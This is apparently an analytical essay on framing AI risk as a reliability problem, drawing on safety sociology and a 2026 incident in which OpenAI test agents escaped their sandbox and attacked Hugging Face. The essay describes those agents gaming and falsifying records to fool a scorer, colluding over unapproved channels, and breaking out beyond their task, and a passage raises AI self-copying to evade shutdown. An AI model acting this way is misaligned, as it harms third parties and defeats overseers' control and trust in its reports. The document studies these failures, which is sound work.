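The simplest engineering explanation, a misconfigured sandbox, differs slightly from OpenAI's account, which says that staff had tested and validated the sandbox and that the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. But inadequate containment and supervision explain a great deal. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for these tests, and says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more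 than a hundredfold in some cases when OpenAI ran them with the settings its customers get. In late May, an internal team had seen agents use the internet without permission, yet those who led the response in July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same failure to act. To this extent the Bloomberg editors were right, and ordinary security practice might well have prevented the break-in.

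An inadequate sandbox doesn't explain why hundreds of agents were looking for a way out. OpenAI found four patterns of misalignment behind the behaviour: the agents cheated to earn reward, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Its training had encouraged some of this, because attempts at elaborate cheating became more common during one training run and training then reinforced them. The 198 of 898 test tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

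Many agents got the right answer early on by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, which OpenAI's version did not do. They tried to learn how to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified records that agents were using to test ways to mislead the scorer. An engineer would start from records like these to calculate a failure rate.

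The agents also influenced one another, so they were not independent trials. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. Some joined even after noting in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task, while a few refused. Within a few hours of one agent opening the channel, more than 50 others were using it, so an average rate of misbehavior can mislead. If better settings cut the share of agents that would try something like this from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a company that launched 20,000 agents would still have about two that tried, and the first could recruit others.

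OpenAI had also inadvertently tested whether repairing the gateway would stop the escapes. In early July its security staff closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt a shared service, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had found other ways out. This is better evidence than the first escape that the weakness in the sandbox was only part of the cause, although the staff did not yet understand what they were dealing with, and much stronger containment might have held.

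Pan and colleagues classify escapes during cyber tests as reliability failures, because the system operated outside the conditions its testers had specified. They find faults at all four of their levels: the components, the checks that should stop an agent, the agent's conduct, and the supervision of the test. This is a much fuller explanation than blaming a bad sandbox, and it includes the agents' behaviour without treating them as malicious. The classification is accurate, but by their definition an escape that nobody could ever reverse would also be a reliability failure, so it leaves out whether anyone would get a second chance.

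The incident is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on people withholding serious tasks from systems that have not yet proved themselves. Nobody had given these agents a serious task outside the sandbox, and the main model was never meant for release. The harm came from the test intended to show how dangerous the models were. One incident can't refute a prediction about the coming decades, and people did regain control, but companies' caution about deployment offers little protection during testing.

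### A hearing without a number

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned former researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena, according to Stan (2026), in *More likely than not that humanity loses control*.

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called the field "more like psychology than engineering" because companies grow their systems through training instead of designing them. He feared that a company would think it had solved the problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), he told the council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests.

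New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk" of the worst catastrophe, but none gave a number. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) includes the fullest answer, from OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer. She said she didn't know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She added that OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep the model under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

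Dwyer's standard is stricter than Menin's reaction suggests, and close to the refinery's rule that the company must prove safety first. But if a 1% chance is unacceptable, OpenAI has to show that the chance is below 1%, which means giving a numerical upper limit. Establishing that limit by testing alone would take about 300 clean trials, and nobody can run even one trial of losing control of the world's most capable AI. The ex-ExxonMobil engineer had noticed the same gap ten months earlier. As far as the engineer knew, no major AI company had published the risk it thought remained after its precautions.

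The critics offered numbers, while the companies offered none. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", and Jacob Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control. Both estimates are personal judgments, not rates calculated by counting failures. No one in the room could have given a council member the kind of figure that an aviation regulator expects.

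### Where the description fits

The reliability framing describes some AI dangers accurately and others poorly. Its accuracy depends mostly on whether people can count the failures, whether the system gets around the checks, and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards.

| Danger | Can people count failures? | Does the system get around checks? | Can people repair the damage? | How well the framing fits |
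|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a customer wrong advice | Yes, if the company counts conversations too | No | Yes | Well |
| An agent deletes a database | Yes | Rarely | Usually, from a backup | Well |
| Agents break out of a test | Only if monitors are running | Sometimes | So far | Well on how they got out, badly on why they tried |
| A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it | No | Yes | No | Badly |

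The top two rows describe most of the AI failures that an official is likely to meet this year. Nobody has observed the failure in the bottom row, so its place in the table rests on argument. The choice of framing already has practical consequences for the third row. After the break-in, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring, which any safety inspector would have ordered. It also began training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for better evidence of alignment. An agency that had read only about a faulty sandbox would have had no reason to ask for the changes to model training or the hold.

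## Is it popular because it is comfortable?

An official who blames the break-in at Hugging Face on a faulty sandbox can simply ask for a better one, but one who also blames the agents' training may have to fall out with the White House. This makes the first account easier to accept, whether or not it is right.

Long before anyone applied the question to AI, sociologists asked how organisations in other dangerous industries come to produce plans, audits and calculations that calm people without protecting them.

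### An oil spill on paper

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined how companies and government agencies prepared for reactor meltdowns, nuclear attacks and giant oil spills. He concluded that many of their plans, which he called "fantasy documents", had no chance of working and mainly served as symbols of control.

The idea came from Alaska, where the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a well-known reef in 1989 and spilled roughly 11 million gallons of oil. Clarke, who had been studying plans for nuclear war, went to Valdez, where the Trans-Alaska pipeline ends. Reading in the public library, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

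The oil industry had plans and claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* (2010) also gives a forecast from the industry's documents of what would happen to 4,000 barrels.

| What would happen to the oil | Barrels |
|---|---|
| It evaporates or weathers away | 400 |
| Skimmers collect it at sea | 1,000 |
| It disperses | 1,000 |
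| Crews recover it from the shore | 1,500 |
| Nobody recovers it | 100 |

On these figures, crews would recover 2,500 barrels, or 62.5%. Clarke wrote that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20%. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where crews can succeed, and applied them to a large spill. Government agencies approved the plan.

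The management scholar Mauro Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book, thought its key contribution was to explain how organisations turn uncertainty into a risk that looks acceptable. They do this by comparing a rare disaster that nobody knows how to handle with a common one that they handle every year. Electricity companies, for example, know how to restore power after a storm, and they based their plans for reactor accidents on their plans for natural disasters. Sharkey's case for the phrase "AI accidents" relies on a similar comparison, because it places a biased algorithm and a paperclip maximiser on the same scale. The scale gives officials a familiar place to start, but it may also lead them to assume that whatever works for the biased algorithm will work for the paperclip maximiser.

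As Guillén explains, these plans come out of disputes among companies, regulators, courts, consultants, local governments and protesters, and some of the people who write them may believe them. Clarke did not think that a few powerful people invent them to fool everyone else. Guillén criticized Clarke for suggesting in some parts of the book that symbolic plans change nothing, and in others that they make disasters worse because people who think they have a good plan become less careful. Guillén suspected that they do make things worse but wanted better evidence. Clarke also described several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm, so having a plan isn't a bad sign if there is evidence that it would work in the conditions it covers.

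### Checking the checks

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied a different source of reassurance, auditing. He described how it grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to hospitals, universities and the environment. Politicians wanted organisations to answer for what they did, but an outsider can rarely judge a surgeon's or a chemist's work directly, so auditors tend to check whether the organisation has a system for checking itself.

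Environmental audits show what can go wrong. BS 7750, a British standard published in 1992, required a company to write an environmental policy, set itself targets, keep records and review its progress. It did not limit how much pollution the company could release. Suppose one factory lawfully releases 100 tonnes of solvent a year, sets a target of 95 and meets it. Its neighbour releases 10 tonnes but keeps poor records. The first factory could pass the audit and the second could fail, although the second exposes people living downwind to less solvent.

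Power also noticed that when auditors miss a fraud, people usually blame those auditors and demand more auditing. Few ask whether an audit could have caught it.

The White House Accord has the structure that worried Power, since its layers check a company's controls but do not set how safe a model must be. Checking controls can still be useful. Accountants know from long experience that requiring a second employee's approval prevents a certain kind of theft, so checking for that requirement helps them judge whether the money is safe. Nobody has comparable evidence that a developer with well-run controls produces models that stay under control. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that the field has no universal standards for testing safety and security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*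 (2026).

### Why can't others borrow aviation's record?

People who describe AI danger as a reliability problem often point to aviation, where engineers achieved something close to a miracle. The sociologist John Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, tried to explain how they did it. Since no test can last long enough to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require, engineers make up the difference on paper by using duplicate parts. If each of two independent parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance that both fail is

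0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million

But the parts are seldom fully independent. Birds fly in flocks, so if one engine hits a bird, the other is more likely to hit one too, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. Testers also can't be sure that a test resembles real life in every way that matters, which Downer calls "the problem of relevance". Regulators fire freshly killed birds from a cannon into an engine at full power, and specialists still argue about which birds to use, how many and how fast. Downer's paradox is that the reliability calculations shouldn't work, yet airliners turn out to be about as reliable as the calculations predict.

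He argues that regulators really rely on how earlier, very similar aircraft performed over millions of hours, rather than on the calculations. They check that the new design changes little and expect roughly the same performance. Manufacturers have refined one basic design for almost seventy years. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, although both would have saved fuel. They also investigate accidents thoroughly. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed, and airliners now have oval ones. That lesson still applies because airliners have changed so little.

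Concorde flew more than twice as fast as other airliners and needed new wings, new alloys and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway. It had one serious accident in 27 years, near Paris in 2000, but only 14 aircraft entered service and they made about 50,000 flights in total. Downer puts the number of Boeing 737 flights over the same period at about 232 million. At Concorde's crash rate, 737s would have crashed about 4,600 times. A single crash is too few for a precise rate, but Concorde clearly owed much of its reputation for safety to how little it flew. Its builders and regulators had the same profession, rules and vocabulary as everyone else in aviation, but they lacked evidence from similar aircraft.

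Nuclear engineers are in a similar position. The world had about 400 working reactors before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and their designs varied far more than those of airliners. Downer calculates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be a tenth of what regulators need to demonstrate the required reliability. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) extends the argument to deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence. Aviation can lose its advantage too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the failure ominous because it came from a simple, preventable error.

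AI companies have plenty of service experience, since millions of people use their models every day, but they lack a stable design. They replace their leading models within months, and each new model learns its behaviour afresh, so a flaw that engineers removed from one model may return in the next. There is no service experience of losing control of a very capable system.

On Downer's account, people can still collect some evidence of AI reliability. An insurer that used one unchanged model to sort claims for five years would know a good deal about how often it failed. But anyone who wants evidence as good as aviation's would have to keep designs unchanged for years at a time. An official who took the comparison with aircraft seriously might therefore end up asking developers to slow down, much as the campaigners for a pause do.

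### Safety words without safety numbers

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the technology industry, argue that something like this borrowing is already happening in defence. They start with how safety engineers decide what is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, developed some of the first formal risk analyses. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and public institutions should decide which ones to accept. Engineers can then turn that decision into a number. One common scale sets *safety integrity levels* for protective systems such as emergency shutdowns.

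| Safety integrity level | Chance that the protection fails when someone needs it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

At level 3, a plant's emergency shutdown system may fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and its makers have to show why they believe it will meet that standard. They usually do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

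Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers kept the term but dropped the number and the place. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help choose a target, whereas engineers choose the target first and use the safety case to show they have met it. Developers also promise that a model won't undermine their safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "undermine" or "catastrophe" or saying how unlikely either should be. Khlaaf and West make the same complaint about "red-teaming", which in computer security means a realistic staged attack on an organisation. AI companies use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model.

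Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for military use. They say it tested the models' general abilities instead of building on existing military safety standards, and it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Aviation regulators certify one aircraft design for stated conditions and would never certify vehicles in general. Similarly, a good score on general puzzles can't show that a model is fit to help choose targets. An officer who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the usual military standard applies. The Navy's chief information officer was more cautious and did not recommend commercial models for operational use.

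Khlaaf and West blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations far more than defence officials. They also think that talk of existential risk and of a race with China has helped to justify lower standards for military AI. They therefore criticise both framings that officials hear. They do not object to reliability as an aim, and would like defence agencies to apply the traditional version, including its numbers.

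The argument rests mostly on comparing documents and includes no count showing that military systems tested in the new way fail more often. It also treated the idea that models might act against safety measures as speculative, and a year later OpenAI's agents got around theirs. But developers have still not published the missing numbers.

### What would each explanation predict?

The two explanations for the framing's popularity imply different behaviour, especially when reliability becomes expensive or embarrassing.

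| | If officials like the framing because it is accurate | If they like it because it is comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Money | They pay for the costly parts, such as laboratories and staff who can check a company's claims | They adopt the cheap parts, such as guidelines and voluntary audits |
| Bad test results | They accept the results and act on them | They find reasons to set them aside |
| Stopping | They say in advance which result would stop a system | They leave that open |
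| Failures | They change the description when an event doesn't fit it | They call each failure a lapse in procedure |

Nuclear power offers a precedent for the comfortable response to failure, which is to keep trusting the risk calculations. Before 2011, experts often put the chance of a severe accident at one in 100,000 years for each reactor. Downer cites an estimate that serious meltdowns have happened about once in every 3,000 reactor-years, more than thirty times as often. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) found that the calculations kept their authority because experts and journalists explained each disaster as an exception, so none counted against the method. Some reactors do have faults that others lack, and Germany and Japan changed their policies after Fukushima. But American regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after the disaster, and general confidence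 in the method recovered.

### Scoring 2025 and 2026

Washington's spending record supports the explanation that officials favour the reliability view because it is comfortable. The Accord costs the government almost nothing, the June order relies on existing agencies, and the sum that Senate appropriators set aside at CISA for AI-enabled security testing is tiny compared with an AI laboratory's budget. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill went a year without a vote. Britain did better by paying for an institute with its own technical staff.

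The evidence on how officials respond to bad results is more favourable to them. Early in 2026, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to break into secure computer systems. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) quotes Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies as saying its release "spooked the federal government". After Anthropic told the administration about the model, a president who dislikes regulation ordered a review scheme for such models. Officials who wanted only comfort could have ignored the news. But they were alarmed by how much the model could help attackers, which is a misuse problem, and because the details of the scheme are classified, outsiders can't tell whether a poor result has ever delayed a release.

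The clearest evidence is on stopping conditions, and it supports the comfort explanation. The Accord and the voluntary June order have none, and the bills that would let someone halt a model are still proposals. The European Union is a partial exception because the Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model, though nobody has published what test result would lead it to do so.

President Trump was more specific in September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning of extinction. "It's going to be fine," he told a reporter. "We'll always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." On Thursday night he told reporters that he wasn't worried about the pace of progress, only about failing to win in AI.

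An emergency stop is ordinary safety equipment, and a government that wanted one could specify it by stating which systems it stops, who operates it, how quickly it works and how often it may fail. No agency has stated any of this, so nobody can rate the president's gear even at level 1 of the safety integrity scale. Coxon objected that a capable system might already have copied itself to other computers, so unplugging it in one place would leave the copies running.

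An offhand answer to a reporter isn't government policy, and Trump signed the Accord later that month. His advisers also disagreed. An industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were among the most worried, while most of the administration wanted faster development. Still, the remark comes close to Clarke's definition of a symbolic plan, since it is a promise that a control will work when nobody has built or tested it.

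The response to failures is harder to judge. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other people's systems, the Super Intelligence Force complained of late notification and said that companies must answer for their products. Both complaints are about the companies' conduct and treat the agents' behaviour as one more defect. Members of Congress changed how they described the danger much more, and several began to write openly about catastrophe and loss of control. Overall, the executive branch behaved more as the comfort explanation predicts, and a good part of Congress more as the accuracy explanation predicts, though mostly in letters and proposals.

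These scores need some caution. An official who thinks the framing is accurate might still start with the cheap parts because of a small budget and an impatient boss. An agency may want to set a stopping condition but lack the legal power. Companies lobby against costly rules, and Congress is slow even on issues it cares about. After Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which was unusually fast. By December 2026, only five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face. The comfort explanation predicts inaction, but a divided government usually fails to act anyway, whatever it thinks about AI.

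### Comfortable and possibly still right

Even if officials like the reliability framing because it's comfortable, it may be true. Patients prefer a diagnosis that comes with a treatment, and sometimes they have that illness. What comfort does is reduce the value of officials' agreement as evidence. Suppose that officials would accept the framing nine times in ten if it were true, and eight times in ten if it were false. Someone who started out undecided and then saw officials accept it should update only slightly:

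chance that it is true = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The numbers are invented, but whenever the two are close together, officials' approval is almost no evidence for or against the framing. People then have to judge the framing by looking at AI systems.

Defenders of the framing can also reply that institutions grow comfortable with methods because those methods worked. Aviation regulators trust accident investigations because the investigations made flying safer, by drawing lessons from decades of other people's mistakes. This is a good reply where the experience applies. It is weaker for Concorde, because the engineers were just as used to their methods but the aircraft was too new for those methods to have earned that trust.

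Cheap measures can also be useful. Incident reporting costs little, and according to Downer, learning from failures is half of how aviation became safe. An official who sets up a good reporting system for AI has done something valuable, though the system would be more useful if companies also kept their designs stable for long enough to use what they learned.

People who talk about extinction can benefit from their framing too. In September 2026, several critics told the Associated Press that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had something to gain from describing their products as a threat to humanity. Both companies were preparing to go public, and the midterm elections were approaching. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the conversation had again shifted from existing harms, such as the use of AI in weapons systems that kill people, to existential risk. Harrison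 Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought the leading companies were using safety to keep out smaller competitors and attract investors.

Shoker worries that talk of extinction takes attention away from present dangers, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears extinction himself, thought the companies' talk was meant to "dissipate and redirect" the public's willingness to act. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for years. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be expensive to do just for show.

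Some of the people giving these warnings also had more to lose than to gain. Coxon resigned, as did Joe Benton, another member of Anthropic's alignment team. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for international safeguards that would let countries slow automated AI research, which their own employers do. The resignations and the letter are hard to explain as marketing, though they don't show that the warnings are right.

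Companies, like officials, can be tested by whether they accept burdens. Conrad Stosz used to lead the government's AI testing centre and now works for an outside evaluator that has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He observed that the companies were promising to write their own auditing rules and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre, which could provide it. Stosz's employer would gain if companies hired more outside evaluators, so his complaint about how they choose them goes somewhat against his interest. He also wondered whether evaluators working inside a company could investigate thoroughly and remain independent.
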